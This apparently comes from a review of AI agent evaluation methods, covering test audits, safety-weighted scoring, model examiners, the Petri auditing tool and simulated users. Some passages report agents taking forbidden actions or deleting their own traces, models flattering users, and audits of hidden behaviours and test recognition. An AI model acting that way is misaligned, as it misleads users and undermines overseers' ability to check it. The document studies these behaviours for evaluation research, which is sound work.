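The corrected rate of 33.2% isn't an estimate of the agents' true success rate, because TestJack examines only accepted attempts and so can lower a score but never raise it. It assumes that the official tests require nothing beyond the task description, but OpenAI's audits found many tasks in both versions of SWE-bench where this was false and the tests rejected correct solutions. Those wrongly rejected attempts still count as failures in the corrected rate. TestJack may also miss faults in the attempts it examines, so the rate could instead be too high.

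TestJack can be roughly compared with human reviewers on SWE-bench Pro. OpenAI's engineers judged that 9.4% of the benchmark's public tasks were broken mainly because the tests checked too little, while TestJack overturned 29.2% of passing attempts. The engineers reviewed only suspicious tasks and counted tasks instead of attempts, so the figures need not conflict. TestJack may also apply the task descriptions more strictly than an engineer would.

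That reading again depends on a model's opinion. Anybody can confirm that a solution fails a test by running it, but deciding whether the task required the tested behaviour takes judgment, and here one model wrote the test and another reviewed it. For example, one DeepSWE task asks for output to a named file, without mentioning names that contain a colon. The reference solution handles them and many agents' solutions don't. TestJack attributed this to an unclear description and did not count it against the agents, but it will often be hard to tell an implied requirement from an unclear one.

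TestJack's cheaper variant audits up to three rounds of randomly chosen attempts per task, then runs every test it finds on all the other attempts at that task. On three of the benchmarks, this cost $4,037, about 15% of the price of auditing every attempt, and caught 72.4% of the faulty attempts that the full audits had found. But it also overturned 63.6% of all passes, compared with 43.2% for the full audits of the same attempts, and only about half of its verdicts matched those of the full audits. Yao and colleagues attribute most of the disagreement to unclear task descriptions. The variant doesn't review a shared test again for each solution that fails it, so a doubtful test that would affect one attempt in the full audit can affect dozens in the variant.

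Even so, a dispute over a test is easier to settle than one over a model grader's score. A sceptic can read the test's few lines of code, compare them with the task description and run them. The graders in Li's study only read each fix, so they left no comparable check to rerun.

The experiment also suggests that writing more thorough tests in advance would not be enough, because most of the faults came to light only when the auditor could see what a particular agent had done. When TestJack wrote extra tests after studying only the task and its reference solution, it found 13.4% of the faults that the full audits found. SWE-ABS, an existing system that strengthens tests without looking at agents' attempts, found 9.9%.

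### Scoring the route as well as the result

All of these checks examine the environment's final state, and some failures leave no trace there. An agent might read private records it had no reason to open, or send a message and then delete its own copy. Other failures are visible in the final state, but the checks detect them only if someone thought to test for them.

*Claw-Eval* collects three kinds of evidence: a record of the agent's actions, logs kept by the services it used, and a snapshot of the environment when it stops. The agent can't see the logs or the grading material while it works. From this evidence the test computes

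$$\text{score} = s_{\text{safety}} \times \left(\alpha\, s_{\text{completion}} + \beta\, s_{\text{robustness}}\right), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

Completion is scored against a weighted list of requirements. A program checks them where possible, and a model grader assesses the rest. For safety, 86 tasks prohibit certain actions, 125 in all, and taking any one of them sets the whole score to zero. Robustness measures how well the agent recovers from errors that the test introduces deliberately, such as a service refusing a request, and is scored as the share of affected tools that the agent later gets to work.

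With illustrative weights of 0.8 for meeting requirements and 0.2 for recovering failing tools, an agent that meets 90% of the requirements and recovers two of three failing tools scores 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.85, above the pass mark of 0.75. If it also takes a forbidden action, it scores 0. A check of the outcome alone might well pass the agent in both cases.

The formula sets robustness to 1 when no errors occur. The main comparison of the 14 models ran without introduced errors, so every attempt received full marks for recovery, and the ranking doesn't reflect how well the models recover. An agent that did nothing would also receive the $\beta$ share of the score, because it would break no rules and meet no errors.

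Ye and colleagues measured recovery in a separate experiment by making between 0% and 60% of requests to the services fail or stall. The share of tasks that a model solved at least once in three attempts hardly changed, but the share that it solved all three times fell by up to 24 percentage points. An evaluation that counted only the best of several attempts would have missed most of this decline. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best, with the share it solved all three times dropping from 70.8% to 56.5%.

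They also tested whether a model could do all the grading by itself. Gemini 3 Flash received the full conversation, every tool call and the source code of the official grader. Across more than 2,000 attempts by five models, it missed 12 of the 27 safety violations that the combined method found (44%), and 15 of 118 problems with recovery (13%). With only 27 safety violations, the true miss rate for them could plausibly be between about 28% and 63%.

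This grader had access to nearly all of the trajectory, although Ye and colleagues present the result as a case against graders that lack such access. When it was also given the service logs, it missed the same 12 violations and raised two false alarms. It did not apply the rules reliably and sometimes excused the agent's actions. A program that compares each action with a list of forbidden ones doesn't have that problem. The result supports using programs to check clear rules and gives reason to doubt that adding more evidence to a grader's prompt will fix its mistakes.

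Process scores are harder to justify when the rule is less clear. In 38 of the tasks, a simulated client reveals what it needs only if the agent asks. Success had almost no correlation with the number of rounds (0.07), but a strong one with a rating of how well the agent chose and ordered its questions (0.87). The second correlation is partly circular, because the tasks' own criteria include the questioning strategy and a model grader assigned both scores. The finding that longer conversations did not help is still useful to developers.

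Other tests score the steps an agent takes in different ways. *ClawTrack* (2026) reviews several, including one that gives credit for reaching checkpoints and one that records where something abnormal happened in an apparently successful attempt. Such tests remain a minority. Few of the interactive tests that Xuan and colleagues mapped measured recovery or robustness.

Outcome checks are cheap to run and easy to reproduce. They also let an agent solve a problem in a way the test's author never imagined, which a required sequence of steps would penalize. When the quality of the agent's route is a matter of opinion, a person or model has to judge it, and the model graders in *AgentRewardBench* did this poorly.

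Forbidding specific actions avoids much of the difficulty, because the agent can still complete the task in any other way and a program can enforce the prohibitions. These prohibitions catch only the harms that their designers foresaw, but a test that scores only the final state will miss many of those same harms.

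## Can another model act as the examiner?

State checks cannot grade an explanation or a mathematical argument, because there is no resulting state to inspect, and model graders have known biases when they judge such work. Several research groups have therefore made the grading model act more like an oral examiner, who can ask follow-up questions, give hints or answer queries. Such an examiner also influences the work it judges, so two systems may score differently because one received easier questions or better help.

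### Altered questions and memorized answers

In *LLM-as-an-Interviewer*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4o interview six models. GPT-4o first altered a question from an existing benchmark. If the model answered incorrectly, GPT-4o gave feedback without revealing the solution, and the model tried again. GPT-4o then asked a follow-up question, for example about how the model reached a step or about a fact its answer left out.

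In mathematics problems, the alteration usually replaces a number with a letter. For example, a cake recipe that needed 1.5 cups of flour now needs y cups, so the right answer is a formula and a memorized number is no longer correct. To test this defence, Kim and colleagues trained two small open models, OLMoE and Zephyr, on several mixtures of data, some of which contained the test questions.

| Average accuracy on the MATH benchmark | Original questions | Altered questions |
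|---|---|---|
| OLMoE, test questions not in training | 8% | 5% |
| OLMoE, test questions in training | 69% | 12% |
| Zephyr, test questions not in training | 8% | 2% |
| Zephyr, test questions in training | 42% | 11% |

The alteration cut the contaminated models' unfair advantage from 61 points to 7 for OLMoE and from 34 to 9 for Zephyr. But the contaminated models still scored at least twice as high as the clean ones, and the clean models scored so close to zero that the test could hardly measure their ability.

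Replacing numbers can also make a problem harder for reasons unrelated to memory. In one interview from Kim and colleagues, GPT-4o replaced four numbers under a square root with letters. The question can be answered with a formula in those letters, but Llama 3.1 70B guessed 1 for all three integers it had to find. Llama eventually succeeded by using, by its own account, the exact values of the four numbers, which presumably came from the interviewer's feedback. All six models did worse on their first attempt at the altered questions than on the originals (GPT-4o fell from 55.3% to 44.4%). Some of that drop may come from missing information, and some from stricter grading, since the interviewer also assesses the reasoning.

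*JudgeAgent*, a system by Shi, Jiang and colleagues (2025), writes new questions from a benchmark's reference texts. GPT-4.1 splits the texts into passages, picks out the entities in each one, such as diseases or organs, and links entities that occur in the same passage or document. The system starts from an entity in one of the benchmark's original questions, follows these links, collects a passage at each step, and has GPT-4.1 write a question from the collected passages. In one medical example, it moved from abdominal injuries to injuries of the spleen and the duodenum. The model under test failed every question that combined an abdominal injury with a duodenal one, which pointed to a specific gap in its knowledge.

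The difficulty of the next question depends on the average score so far:

$$\bar{s} = \frac{1 \cdot n_{\text{easy}} + 1.5 \cdot n_{\text{medium}} + 2 \cdot n_{\text{hard}}}{N}$$

Each $n$ is the number of correct answers at that level, and $N$ is the number of questions asked. The next question is easy if $\bar{s}$ is at most 0.5, medium if it is above 0.5 but at most 1, and hard if it is above 1. The system begins with three benchmark questions, which count as medium if they have no difficulty label. A model that gets two of three medium questions right has an average of 1.0, so its next question is medium. If it answers that one correctly, its average rises to 4.5 / 4 = 1.125 and the next question is hard.

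Shi and colleagues ran a contamination test like Kim's. Training Llama 3 8B on the benchmark questions raised its accuracy from 62.2% to 82.5% on a medical exam and from 48.8% to 88.5% on questions about news articles. On the first round of newly written questions, its accuracy fell by 4.4 points on the medical exam and rose by 1.3 points on the news questions. The largest gain on new questions for any of the three models they trained was 6 points. This is stronger evidence than Kim's, because the models that hadn't been trained on the benchmark questions scored well above zero. However, GPT-4.1 also writes the answers to the new questions, so its mistakes become part of the answer key.

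Shi and colleagues tested whether the examiner diagnoses weaknesses correctly by having it write advice for each model, which then retried the original questions. GLM4-Flash, the weakest model, improved from 80.1% to 92.8% on the medical exam. The advice might have given away answers, but advice written for different questions on the same concepts helped nearly as much (7.1 points against 9.1 in a separate comparison). When the examiner asked no follow-up questions, its advice still produced a gain of 6.4 points, about half of the total. The experiment shows that the examiner can give useful advice, which is easier than scoring models accurately.

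### Feedback and hints

Feedback can change which model looks better. In Kim's mathematics interviews, Qwen2.5-Math solved 30.3% of the altered problems on the first attempt and Llama 3.1 70B solved 25.4%. After two rounds of feedback, Llama reached 55.2% and Qwen 48.3%. Someone choosing a model to work alongside people might reasonably prefer Llama, if the feedback resembled what people would give.

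Four of the paper's authors checked how often three different interviewers did their job correctly.

| Share of correct actions | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altering the question | 89.5% | 84% | 73% |
| Giving feedback | 85.8% | 73.5% | 58.1% |
| Asking a follow-up | 93.8% | 85% | 62% |

Even GPT-4o sometimes criticized correct work, repeated itself, or treated the reference solution as the only valid one. It did worse in the printed interview. When asked to explain its solution, Llama 3.1 70B simplified 234/52 to 9/4 instead of 9/2, then gave the square root of 32 as 4. GPT-4o called the explanation "generally correct" and objected to a multiplication that does not appear in it. Llama apologized and repeated both errors.

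Kim and colleagues also report that interviews weaken length bias. On factual questions, longer answers received higher scores at first (a correlation of 0.37), but this correlation faded over later rounds. By the third round, though, five of the six models had precision above 95%, so the scores varied too little to correlate strongly with length.

Programming tasks give an examiner more to comment on. Rontogiannis, Peyrard and colleagues (2025), in *Interactive Evaluation of Large Language Models for Multi-Requirement Software Engineering Tasks*, used 55 tasks from an existing benchmark, DevAI, that split into 365 requirements. One task is to build a program that recognizes the mood of tweets. The program must load a certain dataset, clean it, turn the words into numbers, train a classifier and save its accuracy to a file. Most of these steps depend on earlier ones, so the score counts a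 requirement only if its prerequisites are also met:

$$S = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} g(r_j)\cdot \mathbb{1}\left[\,g(r_i) = 1 \text{ for every prerequisite } r_i \text{ of } r_j\,\right]$$

Here $m$ is the number of requirements, and $g(r_j)$ is 1 if a model grader finds requirement $r_j$ satisfied. A model that loads the wrong data can therefore lose credit for good work later. The interviewer model is meant to prevent this by writing a hint based on the reference solution, the program and any error messages. The model under test then rewrites its program, and the process repeats until the interviewer accepts the program or the rounds run out. The table gives Rontogiannis and colleagues' results with GPT-4.1 mini as the interviewer.

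| Model under test | Requirements met alone | Requirements met with hints |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 35.5% | 6.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 46.8% | 54.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 55.0% | 45.6% |
| o3-mini | 55.8% | 56.7% |
| o4-mini | 50.6% | 58.9% |

Rontogiannis and colleagues conclude that single-turn tests "severely underestimate" what models can do. Their figures support this for at most two models, since two others got worse and o3-mini barely changed. GPT-3.5 Turbo often failed to return the whole program after a hint and lost track of earlier corrections. The score with hints thus depends partly on whether a model can repeatedly reprint a long program without dropping parts, which a coding agent that edits files doesn't need to do.

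The hints also revealed a lot. The interviewer is instructed to start with minimal hints, but it may copy code from the reference solution if a mistake persists. It is also instructed to supply the reference code that downloads the dataset. One hint to o3-mini named the function, the dataset and the exact configuration to use. This probably explains why every model improved most on requirements about datasets and the software environment.

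### A judge that answers yes or no

A stricter design limits the examiner to a few words. In *Interactive Benchmarks*, Yue, Zhu and colleagues (2026) give the hidden solution to a judge model and allow the model under test 20 rounds. In each round, the tested model can ask a question or submit a final answer. The judge answers questions with "yes", "no", "both" (partly true and partly false) or "irrelevant", and marks final answers correct or incorrect. A wrong submission uses up a round but doesn't end the attempt.

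The logic test consists of 46 situation puzzles. In one, a child coming out of school knocks a man over and taunts him, and the man is delighted. The explanation is that the child demands to know which class he is in, and the man, who is nearly 30, is pleased to look young enough for school.

All six models scored 0% when they had to explain the puzzles without asking questions. This was by design, because Yue and colleagues kept only puzzles whose text leaves the explanation open. The zeros suggest that none of the models had memorized the solutions, but they don't measure how well the models reason. When allowed to ask questions, Gemini 3 Flash solved 30.4% (14 puzzles), GPT-5 mini 17.4% (8) and Qwen3-Max 4.3% (2). Gemini had solved only 17.4% when limited to five rounds, so the extra rounds helped it.

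With so few puzzles, Gemini's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 19% to 45%. All six models date from the second half of 2025, and three are small or fast versions, so these scores can't be used to judge the leading models of late 2026.

In a second test, the model rebuilds 50 web pages from incomplete descriptions. In each round, it produces a new version and one yes-or-no question about how that version differs from the target. Twenty rounds raised every model's score, but by less than 4 points.

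### Does repeated sampling underestimate ability?

The boldest claim in *Interactive Benchmarks* comes from 52 hard mathematics problems that experts selected from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of advanced academic questions. Yue and colleagues compared the question-and-answer format with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves in at least one of k independent attempts. Pass@k is much easier to satisfy than pass^k, which requires all k attempts to succeed. For each model, they chose k so that the attempts together used about as many tokens (the units of text that models read and write) as its interactive runs.

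Grok 4.1 Fast solved 76.9% of the problems when it could ask questions, and GPT-5 mini solved 73.1%. Across the models, pass@k accuracy was roughly 20% to 50% lower. Yue and colleagues take this as evidence that repeated sampling can underestimate practical ability when the budget is fixed.

The comparison is unfair to repeated sampling, mainly because the judge supplies true information. One problem starts with a list of $n$ different whole numbers between $-k$ and $k$, where $n$ is odd. Each day for $n$ days, a player replaces two numbers $x$ and $y$ with $x+y$ and $-x-y$. The question is how many starting lists can never become all zeros. In the printed run, the model made five guesses about the rule and then asked whether a list can reach all zeros exactly when it contains a zero or a pair of opposite numbers. The judge answered "yes". Counting the remaining lists is then routine, and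 gives

$$\binom{k}{n}\,2^n$$

The model never proved that rule, which is the hard part of the problem. A model working alone could have guessed the same rule, but it would have had to prove it or risk being wrong. It would also have received no information from replies. Nineteen replies with four options each can carry up to 38 bits, in theory enough to pick out one of 270 billion possibilities, though the real amount is much smaller.

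The budgets are not really equal either. The matched k was only 1 for Grok, 2 for GPT-5 mini and Kimi K2, 4 for DeepSeek V3.2, 5 for Gemini and 8 for Qwen3-Max. Grok therefore got a single independent attempt, while in the interactive format it could submit a new answer whenever the judge rejected the last one. Yue and colleagues count only the tokens of the model under test and acknowledge that this leaves out the judge's computation. The counts probably also exclude hidden reasoning, because Grok averaged only 209 tokens for a full solution and 279 for an interactive run of several rounds, which is very little for problems this hard. If so, the interactive runs may have used far more computation than the comparison assumes.

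A better control would keep the 20 rounds but use a judge without the solution. Any advantage that remained would come from dividing the problem into parts and asking about them. The current experiment measures how well a model can use a reliable source of answers. This is worth knowing if the model will work with an expert or can run experiments, but pass@k is a closer measure of what it can do alone.

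### The examiner's share of the score

Yue and colleagues repeated their tests with different judges. In mathematics, Gemini 3 Flash scored between 59.6% and 69.2% depending on the judge, DeepSeek V3.2 between 34.6% and 48.1%, and Kimi K2 between 32.7% and 38.5%. Gemini always came first, but the other two models' ranges overlap. Scores on the situation puzzles also varied with the judge, but the ranking mostly stayed the same.

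The web-page test was much more sensitive to the choice of examiner. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced Qwen-VL-Max as both the judge and the author of the initial descriptions, Grok's score fell from 57.2 to 31.3. This 25.9-point drop is more than six times the largest improvement any model got from 20 rounds of questions. The four models compared stayed in the same order, but Grok's lead over DeepSeek shrank from 2.7 points to 0.4.

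The results of the programming interviews also depended on the examiner. When GPT-4o mini wrote the hints, most models improved only marginally. The *JudgeAgent* experiments used only GPT-4.1 as the examiner, so they don't allow a similar comparison. GPT-4.1 was also one of the models tested, so any leniency towards its own answers could not be detected.

Yue and colleagues also tested the models in two games, which need no judge but where the opponents have a similar influence on the results. Over 5,000 hands of poker, Gemini won an average of 31.8 chips per hand and Grok 27.9, but the results varied so much between tables that the order could easily be due to luck. In another experiment, two simple programs joined the table, one that always bet everything and one that always folded. Each of the six models then won between 401 and 700 chips per hand, almost entirely from the program that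 always bet everything.

The other game is a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each player gets 2 points if both cooperate and nothing if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 points and the other loses 1. Only Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 mini did better than a program that cooperates until its opponent defects, then always defects. The models' ranking changed noticeably with the expected length of the game.

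### Examining conduct

Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic, uses an examiner to look for bad behaviour. There is no hidden solution this time. The process starts with a seed instruction that describes what to look for, such as flattering a user instead of correcting a mistake. An auditor model invents a suitable situation and plays everyone and everything in it except the target, which is the model under test. It writes the user's messages, defines the tools, and makes up what they return, so if the target searches a company's files, the auditor writes the files. A judge model then scores the transcript, by default on 38 scales. (The realism of model-written users is a separate question.)

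In *AuditBench* (2026), a study of methods for finding hidden behaviours in models, Claude Haiku 4.5 was the auditor. It ran 106 seed scenarios three times on each target, with up to 15 turns per conversation. Claude Sonnet 4 scored the roughly 318 transcripts for concerning or bizarre behaviour, and an investigating agent could then read the 50 with the highest scores. The judge's errors matter less here because the investigator can dismiss a false alarm after reading the transcript.

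Petri's results are harder to turn into a rate because the auditor can normally go back to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. If a target misbehaves in 5% of conversations, an auditor that tries 20 independent versions has a 64% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once. The number of scenarios with a bad result therefore depends on how many attempts the auditor makes. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a version of Petri in which the auditor cannot go back, so each audit is one continuous conversation and measurement is simpler.

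Petri's developers found that its absolute scores were unstable across the default mix of seeds, but that comparisons between models were still informative. They also found that a weak auditor limits what an audit can uncover. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) recounts both findings and adds an outside test of the scoring in Petri 2.0. The test compared ordinary safe models with "abliterated" ones, which had been altered to remove their tendency to refuse harmful requests. On the scale for concerning behaviour, a randomly chosen result from an altered model scored higher than one from a safe model more than 99% of the time. Most of the variation in scores came from the target model and little came from the auditor or judge. Ten repeats were enough for a stable comparison.

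This check is useful but easy, because a model without its safeguards should be simple to tell from a safe one. The 99% figure covers only the combinations of auditor and judge that proved reliable. The researchers set out to show that at least one of the 38 scales works, so it is still unclear how many of the others do. They also used models small enough to run locally and turned off Petri's measures to keep targets from recognizing the test.

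An audit's results depend on the auditor's instructions as well as its ability. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) reports that the behaviour an auditor brings out can depend on background material, which some developers give it to make the scenarios more realistic. Two laboratories that report Petri scores may therefore have run quite different tests, and comparing their models requires the same seeds, auditor, background material and judge.

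## Can a model stand in for a human user?

To finish most of its tasks, a customer-service agent needs a customer who explains the problem, answers questions and agrees to changes. People are slow, expensive and inconsistent in that role, so most tests of conversational agents use a simulated user, a language model that plays the customer. Like a model examiner, a simulated user can make a task easier or harder for the system it tests, even when no one intends it.

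### What the customer decides

In *τ-bench* and its successors, the simulated user receives a private brief with the customer's goal, the facts the customer knows, and sometimes a personality. It also receives standing rules, and *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) quotes the current ones: reveal information gradually, wait for the agent to ask for details, invent nothing, and continue until the goal is met.

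These rules leave open many choices that affect the agent's chance of success. Yusuf Rossi's attempt failed after he named his two items one at a time. If he had named both in his first message, the agent would probably have put them in a single exchange and passed.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, present two conversations about returning the same air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and zip code, the human customer typed "Daiki Johnson 80273". When it asked which order he meant, he wrote "I am not sure". GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences and confirmed the item, the order and the refund method in one message. The conversation with the human took eight turns, and the one with GPT-4o took three.

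Customers also decide whether to object. In an airline task with GPT-4o as the customer, the agent pointed out that the booking GPT-4o had named was for a different trip. GPT-4o apologized but still told the agent to add three bags to that booking. The human customer in the same task refused to confirm the agent's changes and repeated that the agent had the wrong reservation.

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added phone-support tasks in which the simulated user operates a mock phone, for example by switching off airplane mode when the agent suggests it. When the agent had to guide the user instead of operating the phone itself, success fell by 18% for GPT-4.1 and 25% for o4-mini.

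Simulated users also make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations in which GPT-4.1 played the customer. The customer made errors in 47% of the airline conversations and 40% of the retail ones. Errors made the task impossible in 13% of the airline conversations and 12% of the retail ones. Phone-support conversations had errors less often (16%, including 6% where the task became impossible), probably because the mock phone determines what the customer sees and the model has less to make up. *AURA* (2025) reports a similar check, in which the simulated user departed from its instructions in 22% of 50 airline conversations. When the customer's error makes a task impossible, the attempt still counts as the agent's failure.

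### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou and colleagues recruited 451 adults in the United States to play the customer in all 165 of *τ-bench*'s original tasks. Three separate groups each covered every task, which gave 495 conversations, all with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Then 31 language models played the customer in the same tasks with the same agent.

The agent succeeded in 63.6% of attempts when people played the customer. It did better with most general-purpose models in that role, reaching 77.8% with the most favourable one. Zhou and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and attribute it to simulated customers being too helpful. Only 1% of GPT-4o's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 29% of people's. GPT-4o was polite in 49% of its messages, compared with 15.3% for people.

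To summarize how closely a simulated user resembles people, they introduced the User-Sim Index, which runs from 0 to 100:

$$\text{USI} = \frac{1}{6}\Big(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100\,(1-\text{ECE}) + \text{Eval}\Big)$$

- $D_1$ covers communication style, such as the length and politeness of messages.
- $D_2$ covers how much information the customer gives and how early.
- $D_3$ covers clarification, including questions, expressions of doubt and challenges to the agent.
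- $D_4$ covers reactions to errors, such as frustration, accusations and changes of plan.
- ECE, the expected calibration error, is the gap between the agent's success rates with simulated and human customers, averaged over groups of tasks of similar difficulty.
- Eval is the agreement between the model's and people's ratings of the agent.

Each of the first four parts averages several measurements. For a measurement with value $M$ for the model and $H$ for people, the score is

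$$\text{Dice} = \frac{2\min(M, H)}{M + H}\times 100$$

GPT-4o's short messages therefore score 2 × 1 / (1 + 29), or about 7 out of 100, and its politeness scores about 48.

The best simulated user, DeepSeek V3.1, reached 76.0. People scored 92.7, which measures how well the three groups of participants matched one another.

| Part of the index | People | DeepSeek V3.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|
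| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 26.4 |
| Information | 97.9 | 86.6 | 71.2 |
| Clarification | 88.0 | 74.5 | 50.8 |
| Reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 | 48.9 |
| Calibration, 100 (1 − ECE) | 91.9 | 88.1 | 91.9 |
| Ratings of the agent | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.7 |
| Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 60.3 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's index is the fourth lowest of the 31 models, mostly because it doesn't write like a customer. But when it played the user, the agent's success rates matched those with people as closely as one group of people matched another. A developer who only wanted a realistic success rate might have done better with Claude 3.7 Sonnet than with the top-scoring model. Zhou and colleagues advise reporting the parts of the index separately.

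More capable models were not reliably better at playing customers. Gemini 2.0 Flash scored 74.7, while the much newer Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 61.7. Four models trained to imitate users or write like people did no better, scoring between 46.9 and 67.2.

The agent also succeeded less often with those four models than with people. The survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes an earlier study in which trained user models lowered assistants' performance, and attributes this to greater realism. But Zhou and colleagues attribute their own result to the specialized models being bad at following complicated role instructions. One of them, UserLM-8B, sometimes began by introducing itself as the customer service agent. A lower success rate is therefore not evidence that a simulated user is realistic.

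### What the customers thought of the agent

After each conversation, participants filled in a survey about whether the agent had completed the task and how good the experience was. GPT-5.1 filled in the same survey and rated the experience much higher than participants did. Its ratings were higher by 55% of the scale for how human the agent seemed and by 18% for the agent's overall performance. It rated task completion slightly lower than participants did.

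The benchmark's database check agreed poorly with the participants' judgments. Participants judged the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that failed the check, and judged it unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. They were therefore about as likely to report success whether the agent had passed or failed.

Faulty tasks probably account for some of this disagreement, since the researchers used the original version of *τ-bench*. But customers are not always the best judges, since an agent should fail for giving a refund that the shop's policy forbids, even if the customer is happy. The check also gives the same mark to a completed request and a correct refusal, which the survey kept separate. Because the check and the survey measure different things, a developer who claims that customers are satisfied needs the survey.

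### How the error varies with difficulty

Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, first tested how much the choice of simulated user matters. They kept GPT-4o as the agent for *τ-bench*'s 115 retail tasks and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate ranged from 67.0% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet as the customer to 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5.

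They then compared simulated users with people on 18 of the tasks. To choose them, they ran every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, which gave each task a success rate of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. They took three tasks from each level. Participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each did four of them. The calibration error is

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i\,\left|\,s_i^{\text{human}} - s_i^{\text{simulated}}\,\right|$$

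where $s_i$ is the agent's success rate at difficulty level $i$ and $w_i$ is the share of the human conversations at that level.

The calibration error for US participants was 15.1 points. At the hardest level, the agent had never succeeded with the simulated user, but it succeeded in 30.8% of conversations with US participants. If each of the six levels has about a sixth of the conversations, this gap adds 30.8 / 6, or 5.1 points, to the error. At the 60% level, the agent succeeded with US participants only 39.0% of the time, and the gap of 21 points adds another 3.5. The other four levels add about 6.5 points in total.

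The formula ignores the direction of each gap, so errors in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. The averages were much closer. The agent succeeded with US participants 45.2% of the time, and the simulated average was 50% because of how the researchers had picked the tasks.

That selection probably also explains part of the gap at the hardest level. If an agent solves a task 20% of the time, it has about a one-in-three chance of failing five times in a row (0.8⁵ = 0.33). The task then looks impossible, but later attempts will sometimes succeed, whoever plays the customer. The levels were unstable, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different one when Seshadri and colleagues reran them with the simulated user told to be less polite. Selection is a less likely explanation for the drop from 60% to 39%, although with three tasks per level, a single odd task could have a large effect.

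Zhou and colleagues and Seshadri and colleagues both found higher success, on average, with simulated users than with people in the United States. But Seshadri and colleagues found that simulated users inflated success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest. They gave every difficulty level equal weight, so the underestimates on the hardest tasks cancelled much of the inflation elsewhere. GPT-4o succeeds on about two-thirds of the full set of retail tasks, so very hard tasks can offset less of the inflation there. The studies also used different agents, and the 14-point gap between 77.8% and 63.6% comes from the most favourable of 31 simulated users, not a typical one.

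### Different groups of customers

Within the US, the agent succeeded in 50.6% of tasks with speakers of Standard American English but only 39.4% with speakers of African American Vernacular English, a variety that many Black Americans speak. The calibration error was 11.7 points for the first group and 20.3 points for the second. The simulated average of 50% nearly matches the first group's success rate but is more than 10 points too high for the second, so a developer who tested only with simulated users would have missed the second group's lower success rate.

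The difference remained after Seshadri and colleagues adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% against 33.4%, though the second figure comes from only 22 participants. All the Standard American English speakers were White and all the African American Vernacular English speakers were Black, so the comparison cannot separate dialect from other differences between the groups. Among participants aged 18 to 34, success rates in India, Kenya and Nigeria ranged from 43.5% to 46.2%, with no statistically significant differences between countries.

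People who act out a script are also an imperfect standard. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users. The customer was the main cause of failure in 62.2% of the human conversations and 40.0% of the simulated ones. Some of the human errors are realistic, since real customers are often vague or misunderstand a question. But a real customer who wants to exchange a lamp doesn't have to remember that from a page of instructions. Part of the lower success with participants may therefore come from the role-play.

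### Following the script

Jain and Sandhu asked a narrower question, which is whether the simulated user obeys its instructions. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote between four and eight criteria for each task, based on the customer's private brief and the standing rules. The same model then graded each conversation. The User Fidelity Score is the share of conversations in which the simulated user meets every criterion:

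$$\text{UFS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \prod_{j=1}^{m_i}\mathbb{1}\left[\,c_{ij}\text{ passes}\,\right]$$

Here $N$ is the number of conversations and $c_{ij}$ is the $j$-th of the $m_i$ criteria for conversation $i$. A single violation gives the conversation a zero.

Seven models played the customer in 375 tasks, with GPT-5.5 always as the agent. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, depending on which model played the customer. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the customer broke at least one of its rules.

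The most common violation was giving information too early. One customer opened a phone-support conversation with "I'm John Smith, by the way" and a phone number, before the agent had asked for either. Early disclosure changed the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, but it saved the agent about one tool call in successful conversations. Customers departed from their goal less often, but this lowered the success rate by about 52 points. A developer who looks only at success rates will notice these departures but miss the early disclosures.

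A test of whether an agent asks the right questions loses some of its value when the simulated customer answers them in advance. The customer can still be realistic, because real callers often give their names unprompted. Conversely, a model could follow every rule and still write nothing like a person. In the phone-support tasks, a program found 54 conversations in which the customer had skipped a required action, but the grader had passed 23 of them on every criterion.

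### Making simulated users less cooperative

Zhou and colleagues tried to make GPT-5 mini behave more like a person on 50 tasks by prompting it to reveal information gradually, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Its polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human rate of 11%, but its expressions of uncertainty rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human rate of 6%. Its index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29.

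Chopra and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Cooperative Simulators*, had more success by searching for good instructions automatically. A language model repeatedly rewrote a program that generates customer personalities. The researchers kept the versions whose conversations most resembled real ones, which for customer-service tasks were Zhou and colleagues' 495 human conversations. People who didn't know which customers were simulated judged the new simulated customers to be human 80.4% of the time, nearly twice as often as the standard ones. Agents trained with the new customers also did better with live users. These results are good evidence that the conversations seem human, but they don't establish that an agent will succeed as often with people as it does with these customers.

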